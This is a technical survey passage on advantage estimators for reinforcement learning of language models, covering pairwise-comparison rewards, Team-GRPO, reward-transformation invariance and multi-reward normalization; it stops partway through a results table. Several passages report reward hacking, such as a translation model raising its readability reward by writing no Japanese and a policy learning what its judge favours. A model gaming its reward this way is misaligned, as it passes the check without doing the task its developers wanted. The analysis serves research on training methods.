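Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, build rewards from a language model that compares responses in pairs. In one version, a response's reward is the number of other responses in its group that it beats. After GRPO's standardization, this is GOPO's rule on a different scale. They claim that the number of wins also reflects how much better one response is than another. It can't do so within a single group that has a consistent order and no ties, because responses adjacent in rank always differ by exactly one win. Averaged over many groups, the difference in wins between two responses reflects the share of the policy's responses that fall between them, which measures how crowded that range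 of quality is.

The other version counts wins against a fixed set of responses from a reference policy. This reward estimates a fixed objective, the probability of beating the reference policy. It is not strictly rank-based, because a response's win count can change while the order of the responses being scored stays the same.

Wang and colleagues consider the fixed reference a benefit because comparing responses with the policy's own creates a moving target. They are right, but their proof includes an extra gradient term for the changing opponents, which training programs leave out because they treat rewards as constants. If programs included it, it would exactly cancel the other gradient term, because a policy's win rate against itself is always one half. The drawback of a fixed reference is that once the policy beats it nearly every time, all the responses in a group have the same number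 of wins and the advantages vanish.

They also recommend the fixed reference on the grounds that it requires less computation, which is true when groups are large relative to the reference set. With eight responses and eight reference responses, as in their main experiments, it takes 64 comparisons per prompt, whereas comparing every pair within the group takes 28.

Both versions did better than using the judge's stated probability that a response beats a single reference response. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and a judge of the same size, the win rate on AlpacaEval was 35.8% with the probability, 38.7% with wins inside the group and 39.4% with wins against the reference set. But each reward in the last two cases combines seven or eight verdicts instead of one, so averaging out the judge's errors could explain the improvement. Running the judge eight times per comparison and taking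 the majority verdict raised the last two win rates to 40.0% and 41.3%.

In one test, Wang and colleagues multiplied the number of wins by factors from 0.05 to 10 and found that results worsened above 1. Standardization would cancel this factor if wins were the only reward. But the runs that produced explicit reasoning also had a reward of 1 for correct formatting, which a large factor makes negligible by comparison. If the test used those runs, it measured the effect of changing the formatting reward's relative weight.

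*RankBuffer* (2026) reduces the amount of judging by keeping a short, ordered list of earlier responses to each prompt. The judge places each new response on that list, then compares only the new responses that fall in the same gap. The method converts the final order into evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1, which GRPO standardizes together with a formatting reward. Qwen3-8B trained this way averaged 57.3 on four chat and writing benchmarks, compared with 53.1 for GRPO when the judge scored each response separately. Counting wins within the group, as Wang and colleagues do, gave nearly the same result but used more than twice as many judge tokens.

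The same Qwen3 model served as the judge in training and on all four benchmarks, so some of that gain may come from learning what this judge scores highly. The experiment also changes two things at once, how the judge evaluates responses and how GRPO uses the result. Dr. GRPO, another baseline, complicates the case against z-scores in open-ended tasks. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it averaged 45.7 with the separately judged scores, more than 7 points below GRPO, whereas Li and colleagues had found that removing the division mostly helped. One possible reason is that the undivided advantages were small, so the model learned less in the 200 steps for which all methods trained.

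## Advantages computed from pairwise comparisons

Counting wins is one way to compare a response with the rest of its group. More generally, a program can apply some function $\phi$ to each reward difference and average the results:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \phi(r_i - r_j).$$

Three choices of $\phi$ give the following advantages for group A, whose rewards are 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 4.4:

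| $\phi(d)$ | Advantage | Group A |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ | leave-one-out | −1.33, −1.07, −0.80, 3.20 |
| $\operatorname{sign}(d)$ | half of GOPO's | −1, −0.33, 0.33, 1 |
| $\sigma(d) - \tfrac12$ | Bradley–Terry win rate minus one half | −0.21, −0.15, −0.10, 0.46 |

In the last row, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The z-score equals the sign rule in a group of two, but it doesn't fit the formula in larger groups because its denominator depends on all the rewards at once.

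With 0/1 rewards, every pair of a correct and a wrong response has a reward gap of 1, so the choice of $\phi$ only scales the leave-one-out advantages by the constant $\phi(1)$.

### Between differences and ranks

The logistic function is nearly a straight line for small gaps and nearly flat for large ones. Widening a gap from 0 to 0.2 raises the win probability by 0.05, while widening it from 3 to 5 adds only 0.04. An extreme reward therefore has limited influence, as with ranks. If the reward model had scored the top response in group A 40.4 instead of 4.4, that response's advantage would have risen from 0.46 to 0.50, and the other three advantages would have changed by about 0.01 each.

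If we create near ties by shrinking the gaps in group A by a factor of 1,000, the logistic advantages all fall below 0.001 in size, whereas ranks and z-scores stay as large as before. The logistic version thus avoids amplifying tiny differences and also keeps one outlier from dominating. Dividing the logistic advantages by the group's standard deviation would amplify the tiny differences again.

The scale of the rewards determines whether the logistic version behaves more like differences or ranks. If the reward gaps were ten times larger, group A's advantages would be −0.45, −0.17, 0.12 and 0.50, close to half the sign rule's. If the gaps were much smaller, the advantages would be about a quarter of the leave-one-out advantages. The method therefore relies on the reward model's gaps matching real preference rates. Preference data constrain large gaps only weakly, but errors in large gaps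 do less harm because the logistic function saturates.

As with rank-based advantages, the expected update increases the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself, but here a narrow win counts for only slightly more than a tie.

### P3O: two responses and their reward difference

An early method of this kind for language models is P3O, which Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*. They started from the policy gradient with the expected reward as the baseline and wrote that baseline as an average over a second response. Swapping the two responses and averaging gives an update that depends only on their reward difference:

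$$\tfrac12\,(r_1 - r_2)\;\rho_1\rho_2\;\nabla_\theta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

Here $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the ratios of each whole response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old policy. Both appear because the second response, sampled from the old policy, is used to estimate the current policy's expected reward. Any constant that the reward model adds to both scores cancels, which Wu and colleagues saw as a major advantage over PPO.

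At the first gradient step on a batch, both ratios equal 1 and the update equals the leave-one-out update for a group of two. P3O differs only in later steps, through the ratios and the clipping. One version clips each response's ratio separately. The other clips the pair jointly by stopping the gradient once the log-ratio between the two responses has moved by more than $\varepsilon$ in the intended direction.

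Wu and colleagues tested P3O on Reddit summaries with a 6-billion-parameter model, and on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues with 1- and 6-billion-parameter models. They plotted reward against KL divergence from the starting model, since a policy can often get more reward by moving further from that model. On summaries, P3O with joint clipping reached almost the same top reward as the other methods at a lower KL divergence. On the dialogues, its reward was 0.1 to 0.3 higher than the baselines'. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, P3O's dialogue responses beat PPO's 57.0% of the time and the starting model's 69.3% of the time.

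P3O's result against PPO is weak evidence for pairwise comparison itself, because P3O also differs from PPO in treating the response as a single action and needing no value network. The result agrees with the later finding of Ahmadian and colleagues that leave-one-out training with two responses beat PPO on the same kinds of task.

The second baseline, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), provides better evidence on whether the size of the reward gap is useful. DPO trains on pairs labelled with a winner, and Wu and colleagues ran it on fresh pairs labelled by the reward model. For any pair, its gradient has the same direction as P3O's, but its weight depends on how strongly the policy already favours the winner, not on the reward gap. On summaries, DPO drifted 25% further than P3O for the same reward. On dialogues, the reward model rated the two nearly level, but GPT-4 preferred DPO's responses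 to P3O's only 45.4% of the time. Keeping the gap may have helped P3O, although the two methods also control drift differently.

### Pairwise-RL: a fixed opponent

A program can also compare every response with the same reference answer. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes Pairwise-RL, a ByteDance method that does this. A language model reads a new response and the reference together and gives the probability that the new one is better. It does this with the two texts in each order, and the average of the two probabilities is the reward, so a response identical to the reference gets exactly 0.5. PPO then uses a value network to compute advantages from these rewards.

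Xu and colleagues argue that saturation protects against reward hacking. Once responses to a prompt clearly beat the reference, further gains in score barely raise the win probability, so training concentrates on closer contests. The same flattening affects prompts where the model does badly, however. If two responses score 3 and 4 points below the reference under a Bradley–Terry model, their win probabilities differ by only 0.03. If they score half a point above and half a point below it, the difference is 0.24. A reference that is far too good therefore slows learning as much as one that is far too easy. (Group z-scores would remove this weighting between prompts.)

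A 70-billion-parameter model trained with Pairwise-RL had an overall internal score of 52.3, compared with 50.9 with ordinary PPO. It scored higher on six of eight public benchmarks, with the largest gain on the reasoning test KOR-Bench (50.2 to 54.2), and lower on the other two, including programming (47.4 to 45.9). But Pairwise-RL changed both the judge and the form of the reward, so better judging could account for the improvement without any benefit from the win-probability objective. In tests on a smaller base model, the pairwise judge agreed with human labels 69.5% of the time on internal data, compared with 65.8% for a model that scored responses separately.

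The team also varied the reference. They sampled several answers from the model before reinforcement learning and used a separate reward model to choose one. For a smaller policy, the overall scores were:

| Reference answer | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Single random sample | 39.2 |
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

The worst of five answers beat a single random answer, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the worst answer's more consistent quality across prompts. They attribute the decline after 30 samples to the reward model's mistakes in picking the best of many. That is plausible, but a half-point drop could also be noise.

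### Pref-GRPO and its control experiment

*Pref-GRPO*, the text-to-image method by Wang and colleagues, uses a judge model to compare the eight images in a group two at a time, with no outside reference. Each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, and GRPO then standardizes these win rates. If the judge's verdicts form a consistent order, each image's advantage is the z-score of its rank.

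Wang and colleagues list larger reward variance as one of the method's benefits, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels this increase. The same happens with the ranks that Niu and colleagues used.

They ran a useful control to separate the win-rate objective from the new judge. It took the scores of the UnifiedReward model, which had driven images towards an unnaturally dark style, and converted those same scores into win rates within each group. UniGenBench and GenEval measure how well images follow their prompts:

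| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 3.04 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 3.14 |
| Win rates from those scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 3.20 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 | 3.26 |

Judging by the example images, the drift toward dark images was much weaker with win rates. Both runs used the same reward model, so the comparison isolates the effect of replacing the distances between scores with ranks. It doesn't test division by the standard deviation, which both runs used, or pairwise judging, because the control's reward model scored each image separately.

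The control is also hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' explanation for the drift, the illusory advantage. If enlarging tiny score gaps caused the drift, ranks should not have helped, because they enlarge such gaps too. More likely, ranks helped because they limit how much one image with an unusually high score can dominate its group. The table also shows that training directly on the scores produced a lower UnifiedReward score than training on win rates, although a policy that exploits UnifiedReward should score higher on it.

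Wang and colleagues call relative comparison the key stabilizing factor. That may be right for the drift in style. But the conversion to win rates accounts for only 12% of Pref-GRPO's lead over score-based training in prompt following on UniGenBench and 26% on GenEval, and the rest came with the change of judge.

They also trained with 10% of the judge's verdicts flipped at random, and the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. Random flips move every image's expected win rate 20% closer to one half, so they add noise without changing how the images rank on average. A judge with a consistent bias, such as favouring saturated colours, would be a harder test.

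### The number of comparisons

Comparing every pair in a group takes $G(G-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 28 for groups of eight and 120 for groups of sixteen. Asking the judge about each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first position, doubles the number. In the timing test by Wang and colleagues, with four groups per step, moving from separate scores to pairwise verdicts raised the time for computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds with groups of eight and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of sixteen. (If the rewards come from a scoring model, the comparisons are mere arithmetic and cost nothing extra.)

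Several changes reduce the number:

- A fixed reference answer needs one comparison per response, or two with both orders.
- Each response can face only a few others. If a program arranges eight responses in a random circle and compares neighbours, it needs 8 comparisons instead of 28. Before any standardization, the expected advantages are the same, but they are noisier.
- Splitting eight responses into two groups of four takes 12 comparisons, also without changing the expected update.
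- Inserting responses one by one into a sorted list takes at most 17 comparisons for eight responses and 49 for sixteen. This assumes a consistent order, and one wrong verdict early in a search can put a response far from its proper place.

### Preferences that go in circles

Pairwise comparisons can produce preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. Suppose three raters see a detailed, a short and a friendly answer. The first ranks them in that order, the second ranks them short, friendly, detailed, and the third friendly, detailed, short. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer detailed to short, two prefer short to friendly, and two prefer friendly to detailed. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score.

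If a group contains one answer of each kind and the majority decides each comparison, every answer wins once and all the advantages are zero. Most groups are less balanced. Suppose the policy gives detailed answers 60% of the time, short ones 30% and friendly ones 10%. The expected win rates, minus one half, are then +0.10 for detailed, −0.25 for short and +0.15 for friendly. Friendly answers gain the most because they beat detailed ones, which are the most common. Once friendly answers become common, short answers gain, and then detailed ones again.

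A policy with one adjustable logit per kind of answer never settles under exact gradients. The update leaves the sum of the logits $\theta_1, \theta_2, \theta_3$ unchanged, and with infinitely small steps it also preserves $e^{-\theta_1} + e^{-\theta_2} + e^{-\theta_3}$. The policy therefore circles around the even mixture. With finite steps the second sum grows, so the swings get wider. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference model pulls the policy inward and can damp the swings.

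Gao and colleagues call this part of the update a rotational field and show that it is not the gradient of any objective unless the comparison equals the difference between two fixed scores, as in the leave-one-out advantage.

Comparing every answer with a fixed reference answer stops training from going in circles, because the objective no longer changes, but the result depends on the reference. If the reference is a short answer, training favours detailed answers, even though the majority would prefer friendly answers to detailed ones. Comparing all pairs in a group at least shows how common cyclic preferences are, because each of the 56 triples in a group of eight can be checked for a cycle.

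### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

The proof that a leave-one-out baseline is unbiased fails for win rates, because a strong response lowers the win rates of the others and with them its own baseline. In this case the damage is only a constant factor. Every comparison hands one response what it takes from the other, so a group's win rates $w_i$ always sum to $G/2$, and

$$w_i - \frac{G/2 - w_i}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\Big(w_i - \tfrac12\Big).$$

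Subtracting the full group mean, which is always one half, gives an advantage of $w_i - \tfrac12$. Using the leave-one-out baseline instead multiplies this by $G/(G-1)$, or 8/7 in groups of eight. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation removes this factor, so both baselines then give the same result.

If a program adds win rates to an ordinary reward before computing advantages, the win rates get $G/(G-1)$ times their intended weight, which makes a slight difference.

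A diversity bonus behaves differently because distance is symmetric, so two responses that are far apart both get a larger bonus. Suppose each response's reward includes its average distance from the others. A distinctive response then raises the other responses' rewards as well as its own, and subtracting the leave-one-out baseline lowers its advantage by the average increase it caused in the others.

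Gao and colleagues give a general rule. Let $\text{own}(y)$ be the reward that a response can expect for itself and $\text{ext}(y)$ the total that its groupmates can expect. The gradient of the group's average reward weights each response by $\text{own} + \text{ext}$. Using no baseline weights it by $\text{own}$, and the leave-one-out advantage by $\text{own} - \text{ext}/(G-1)$. Subtracting the full mean gives the same direction as leave-one-out. Because the last expression rewards a response for lowering the others' rewards, they describe GRPO as a tournament. The resulting weights are:

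| Update | Win rate | Diversity bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the group's average reward | 0 | 2 |
| No baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out, groups of eight | 8/7 | 6/7 |
| Leave-one-out, groups of two | 2 | 0 |

Groups of eight keep 3/7 of the diversity bonus in the true gradient, groups of four keep 1/3, and groups of two keep none. Multiplying the bonus's coefficient by $2(G-1)/(G-2)$ corrects this exactly for any group size $G \geq 3$. This factor is 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight.

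That remedy fails for a reward such as quality multiplied by distance, which Li and colleagues used in their chatbot experiments. One part of this reward is the same for both responses, and the other depends on the difference between their qualities. The baseline weakens the first part and strengthens the second, so no single coefficient can correct both.

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same issue in a different setting. It rewards a response for its similarity to a known good text, in features computed by a frozen network, minus its similarity to the other samples. The reward already counts the similarity between samples twice, as the true gradient requires, and the leave-one-out baseline is modified to account for each reward's dependence on the other samples. With four samples, an unmodified baseline would keep only two thirds of the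 between-sample term.

### Team-GRPO

Gao and colleagues propose an estimator, Team-GRPO, that credits each response with what it adds to the group. If $R(\mathcal S)$ is the total reward of a set of responses, computed as though the set were the whole group $\mathcal G$, the advantage is

$$\hat A_i = R(\mathcal G) - \frac{G}{G-1}\,R(\mathcal G \setminus \{y_i\}).$$

The second term doesn't depend on response $i$, so it is a valid baseline, and the expected update follows the gradient of the group's average reward. Suppose four responses are equally good, three of them are identical, and each response's reward is the fraction of the others that differ from it. The identical responses get 1/3 each and the unusual one gets 1, for a total of 2. Without the unusual response, the total would be 0, so its advantage is 2. Without one of the identical responses, the total would still be 2, which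 scales to 2.67 for a group of four, so each identical response has an advantage of −0.67. The leave-one-out advantages are a third as large, at 0.67 for the unusual response and −0.22 for each identical one.

Team-GRPO needs no further model calls when rewards are built from pairwise distances. In groups of two, removing one response leaves no pair to compare, so Team-GRPO estimates the baseline from the remaining response and the rest of the batch.

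Team-GRPO would be useless for the win rates in Pref-GRPO. They always sum to $G/2$, or to $(G-1)/2$ with one response removed, so every advantage would be zero. Crediting a response for its effect on the group makes sense only if the developer wants to raise the group's total.

### Tests of Team-GRPO

Gao and colleagues tested both estimators on Qwen3.5-9B, using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation in their main runs. In the first large test, the model answered opinion-survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. The reward was twice the share of that country's respondents who gave the same answer, minus the share of the response's groupmates that did. The group's average reward is highest when the model's answers match the country's distribution. On 510 unseen questions, the squared error relative to that distribution was:

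| Method | Groups of two | Groups of four | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

GRPO with groups of two raised the error well above the untrained model's 0.197. In a group of two, the penalty for repeating the other answer in the group cancels, leaving only the reward for popular answers, so the model learned to give the majority answer nearly every time. Training without any baseline, which gives the penalty half its proper weight, ended in between, at 0.131.

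These effects are large, and theory predicted them. But because this penalty is symmetric, GRPO with the larger coefficient would have had the same expected update as Team-GRPO for groups of four or eight. In the earlier four-option experiment, tripling the coefficient brought GRPO with groups of four to Team-GRPO's solution.

The second test used quality multiplied by a diversity term, where no coefficient gives an exact repair. After training on 4,000 chatbot prompts, each model wrote ten responses to each of 400 prompts from NoveltyBench. Its utility score adds up the quality of the responses that differ from earlier ones. The averages over three training runs were:

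| Model | Utility | Distinct responses out of ten | Quality of first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of two | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of eight | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

Team-GRPO has higher utility than GRPO at both group sizes, and the 95% confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero. Its lead persists when the two trained models have drifted equally far from the starting model, and also under a different judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, GRPO's first response is better, so a developer who needs only one good answer per prompt would prefer GRPO here.

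Groups of two are the hardest case for GRPO, and Team-GRPO's lead in utility falls from 1.16 with groups of two to 0.56 with groups of eight. Some of the remaining lead may come from the choice of coefficient. In exact calculations for a similar reward, GRPO with groups of eight reached 70% of Team-GRPO's objective with the default coefficient and 96% with the best one. The NoveltyBench comparison at that group size used the same coefficient for both methods, so it doesn't show how much of the lead would remain after retuning.

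## Which reward transformations leave each update unchanged

A reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero point and perhaps an arbitrary scale, so it helps to know which changes to the rewards leave every advantage the same. If rewards enter the update only through the advantages, these changes leave the update the same too. But advantages that stay the same under a change also can't reflect any information that the change would destroy.

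### What each estimator ignores

In the table below, $c(x)$ and $a(x)$ are numbers that can differ between prompts, while $c$ and $a$ are the same for the whole batch. All multipliers are positive. The function $f_x$ is any strictly increasing function and can also differ between prompts.

| Advantage | Changed rewards that give the same advantages | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred, leave-one-out | $r + c(x)$ | The differences $r_i - r_j$ stay the same. |
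| Group mean, batch standard deviation | $a\,r + c(x)$ | Centring removes $c(x)$, and $a$ multiplies the centred rewards and their standard deviation equally. |
| Batch mean, batch standard deviation | $a\,r + c$ | The batch mean removes only a constant that all prompts share, and $a$ cancels as above. |
| z-score | $a(x)\,r + c(x)$ | Centring removes $c(x)$, and $a(x)$ multiplies the numerator and denominator equally. |
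| Ranks and signs | $f_x(r)$ | $f_x(r_i) > f_x(r_j)$ exactly when $r_i > r_j$, and ties stay ties. |
| Logistic comparison | $r + c(x)$ | The differences $r_i - r_j$ stay the same. |

The z-score row is easiest to see in a form that Vojnovic and Yun give, which contains nothing but reward differences:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{\frac1G\sum_j (r_i - r_j)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{2G^2}\sum_{j,k}(r_j - r_k)^2}}.$$

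A constant cancels in every difference, and a factor cancels in the ratio.

These lists are complete. Two sets of rewards with the same z-scores, for example, can differ only in their mean and standard deviation, because $r_i = \bar r + \sigma \hat A_i$. For the logistic row, consider the response whose reward rises the most under some change. Its lead over every other response grows or stays the same, so its average win probability rises unless all the rewards rose by the same amount.

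Multiplying all rewards by a common factor multiplies the mean-centred and leave-one-out advantages by that factor, which only rescales the step if the loss has no KL penalty. With the logistic comparison, the factor also changes how the advantages compare with each other. Two changes to group A show the difference:

| Advantage | $r$: 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 4.4 | $10r + 3$: 13, 15, 17, 47 | $e^r$: 2.7, 3.3, 4.1, 81.5 |
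|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −1.33, −1.07, −0.80, 3.20 | −13.3, −10.7, −8.0, 32.0 | −26.9, −26.1, −25.1, 78.1 |
| z-score | −0.72, −0.57, −0.43, 1.72 | unchanged | −0.60, −0.58, −0.56, 1.73 |
| GOPO (ranks) | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Logistic | −0.21, −0.15, −0.10, 0.46 | −0.45, −0.17, 0.12, 0.50 | −0.31, −0.18, −0.01, 0.50 |

Under $10r+3$, the logistic advantage of the third response even changes sign.

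For the batch methods, whether the update changes also depends on how the other prompts' rewards change. Suppose the batch contains group A and a second prompt with the same four rewards. If both prompts' rewards change to $10r+3$, the advantages stay the same. If only group A's rewards change, batch-level scaling (group mean, batch standard deviation) raises the advantage of group A's best response from 1.72 to 2.42 and lowers that of the other prompt's best response from 1.72 to 0.24. A program that divides by the standard deviation of the raw rewards is also no longer invariant to $c(x)$, because moving the prompts' averages apart increases that standard deviation.

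MaxRL divides by the group's mean reward, so multiplying rewards by a factor $a(x)$ leaves the update unchanged, but adding a constant changes it. If answers are scored −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, a group of eight with one correct response has a mean of −0.75, and the correct response gets an advantage of −2.33. The method is safe only with the 0/1 rewards it was designed for.

### Equivalent rewards and PPO

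The argument for ignoring $c(x)$ comes from how reward models are trained. Wu and colleagues, who introduced P3O, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by a term $\delta(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. They prove that equivalent reward functions have the same Bradley–Terry loss on every labelled pair, because $\delta(x)$ cancels in the difference between the two rewards. The same holds for the Plackett–Luce loss, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings of several responses. Preference data therefore cannot show which of two equivalent functions is right. A suitable $\delta$ can also reverse the order of any two responses to different prompts, so the data do not support comparing rewards across prompts.

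Wu and colleagues then ask whether an algorithm makes identical updates when it receives equivalent rewards for the same responses. P3O does, because it uses only the difference between two rewards. So does DPO, whose labels depend on the same difference. PPO doesn't, because it subtracts a value network's prediction, which doesn't change immediately when the rewards do.

Suppose two one-token responses earn 1.0 and 1.2 and the value network predicts 1.1. The advantages are −0.1 and 0.1. If we add 3 to both rewards while the prediction stays at 1.1, the advantages become 2.9 and 3.1, and PPO raises the probability of whichever response it sampled. The average update is still correct by the baseline argument, but the mean squared advantage is about 900 times larger.

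Longer responses bring a further problem because PPO usually passes the final reward back to earlier tokens with a decay factor $\gamma\lambda$ per step. The advantage of a token $k$ steps before the end therefore rises by $(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta$. With $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$, the last token gets all of $\delta$ and a token 50 steps earlier gets 8% of it. These differences don't average out. A positive $\delta$ gives more extra advantage to tokens near the end, which favours stopping early, while a negative $\delta$ favours continuing.

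These effects last only until the value network has learned $\delta(x)$. If its predictions rise by the same amount as the rewards, the advantages return to what they were, which is why the theorem assumes the same initial value network for both reward functions. The network should quickly learn a constant shared by all prompts, but a different constant for every prompt is harder to learn, so I expect prompt-specific constants to cause most of the harm. Wu and colleagues' experiments compare the algorithms on a given reward model without adding constants to its rewards, so they don't measure how much of PPO's weaker performance comes from its sensitivity to such constants.

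### When z-scores are already ordinal

Ranks ignore many more changes than z-scores do, but the difference disappears when a group contains only two distinct rewards. Any strictly increasing change to two values is affine, meaning that a factor and a constant can reproduce it. If $f$ sends $u$ to $f(u)$ and a larger value $v$ to $f(v)$, then the factor is

$$a = \frac{f(v) - f(u)}{v - u},$$

which is positive, and the constant is $c = f(u) - a\,u$. The z-score ignores both. It is therefore ordinal for 0/1 rewards at any group size, and for any rewards in groups of two. The factor can be different in every group, but that doesn't matter because GRPO standardizes each group separately.

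This no longer works with three distinct rewards because three arbitrary points need not lie on a straight line, which is why $e^r$ changed group A's z-scores.

Two methods can be invariant to the same reward transformations and still optimize different objectives. On 0/1 rewards, z-scores and midranks (ranks that average over ties) both depend only on which responses are correct. But z-scores lead to the arcsine objective in large groups, while midranks lead to the average success rate. Any rule that first decides which responses are correct and then applies a formula to their number has the same invariance. The developer can choose that formula to weight prompts by difficulty in any way, so proving invariance doesn't justify a particular weighting.

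### The price of ignoring a change

Ignoring $c(x)$ does not change the expected update, because a constant per prompt acts as a baseline. The other invariances are a drawback because they make an estimator produce the same update for problems that have different solutions.

Discarding $a(x)$ removes information about how much is at stake on a prompt. Suppose the reward for a model that plans a car's path subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.1 for braking too hard. If one plan in a group of eight collides and one plan in another group of eight brakes too hard, with all else equal, both get a z-score of −2.65. Centring alone would give them −8.75 and −0.0875. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on planning vehicle trajectories, makes this point by writing GRPO's division as a weight of $1/\sigma$ on each group. It accepts that the weight can help with a single objective, such as correct mathematics, by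 evening out gradient sizes, but warns that it distorts training when the scale of the rewards encodes priorities. If the scale varies between prompts for no good reason, as it may with a learned reward, discarding it helps.

Ranks also discard how much better one answer is than another, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge about GOPO. Suppose one policy always earns 1.4 on a prompt, while another earns 4.4 half the time and 1.0 otherwise. Each wins half of their comparisons, but the second has the higher average reward, 2.7. If the 4.4 becomes 1.5, the order of all the rewards stays the same and the second policy still wins half the time, but its average falls to 1.25, below the first policy's. A developer who wants a high average reward should therefore prefer different policies in the two cases, but no method based on ranks can distinguish the cases.

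### How ordinary code breaks invariance

The proofs in the table apply to the formulas, and training programs often add steps that undo them.

The small constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator of the z-score changes an advantage of $z$ to $z\,\sigma/(\sigma+\varepsilon)$. Adding a constant to all rewards still leaves the advantages unchanged, but multiplying the rewards by a constant does not. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, multiplying all rewards by 10 raises group A's advantages by 6% and those of a group with a standard deviation of 0.1 by 82%. With the usual $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the effect is negligible unless the rewards are almost identical.

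Clipping rewards to a fixed range is more destructive because it can make different rewards equal. A limit of 5 leaves group A unchanged, but after the change to $10r+3$ all four rewards exceed the limit and become 5. Every estimator in the table then gives zero except the one that subtracts the batch mean, which gives all four responses the same advantage. Clipping also affects rank-based estimators, since it creates ties and so isn't strictly increasing. With clipping, even adding a constant to one prompt's rewards can change the update, because it may push them past the limit.

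A KL penalty inside the reward has a similar effect, because the invariances then hold for the reward minus the penalty rather than for the reward alone. Suppose two responses have rewards of 1.2 and 1.4 and penalties of 0.1 and 0.4. Their totals are 1.1 and 1.0, so the first ranks higher. If we multiply the rewards by 10 and leave the penalties unchanged, the totals become 11.9 and 13.6, which reverses the order of both the z-scores and the ranks. P3O's published algorithm also puts the penalty inside the reward, but it remains invariant to $\delta(x)$ because $\delta(x)$ still cancels in the difference. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead, which preserves the z-score's full invariance.

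### Adding several rewards before normalizing

Developers often train on several rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for the required format. The usual method adds them and standardizes the total. Multiplying the total by 10 then leaves the update unchanged, but multiplying only one of the rewards by 10 changes it.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes which reward dominates when several are added together. In large groups with uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between one reward and the final advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The paper's method standardizes each reward separately and then adds the results, which makes both correlations 0.71. The paper proves that each reward can then be multiplied by its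 own positive factor and shifted by its own constant without affecting how the responses compare, and that GRPO and Dr. GRPO lack this property. This is consistent with the table above, which describes changes to the total.

The MO-GRPO paper trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more. Llama-3.2-3B trained with GRPO reached a readability score of 0.90, sometimes by writing no Japanese at all, and GPT-4o-mini preferred its output to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. This win rate was 42.6% with Dr. GRPO and 68.8% with MO-GRPO, which standardizes each reward separately. The two training rewards don't fully explain such differences in win rate. With a Qwen model, Dr. GRPO and MO-GRPO had nearly identical accuracy and readability scores, but their win rates were 69.6%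 and 88.8%.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, use the same separate standardization and then divide by the standard deviation over the batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't enlarge the advantages. With weights $w_k$, the advantage before that last step is

$$\hat A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \bar r_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

The GDPO paper uses groups of two responses and two 0/1 rewards to show that GRPO can give the same advantages to different combinations of rewards. Suppose the first response earns neither reward. The totals are 0 and 1 if the second response earns one reward, and 0 and 2 if it earns both. With the sample standard deviation, GRPO gives advantages of ±0.71 in both cases. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, where both rewards favour the same response.

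Their next example doesn't work. Three responses score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so each response totals 1. They state that GDPO would still produce nonzero advantages, but the second reward is one minus the first, so the two sets of z-scores are opposites and cancel when the weights are equal.

Liu and colleagues also count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce, and take GDPO's higher count as a sign of a more precise signal. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that adding the rewards first maps many different reward combinations to the same advantage, while standardizing each reward separately generally keeps them distinct. But if the developer wants the highest total, two responses with equal totals should get the same advantage. GDPO instead optimizes a total in which each reward's weight on a prompt is $w_k/\sigma_k$.

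### The tool-calling experiment

The main test trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. Each method trained for 100 steps with four responses per prompt. The results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, averaged over five runs, were:

| Method | Live | Multi-turn | Non-live | Average accuracy | Correct format |
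|---|---|---|---|---|---|
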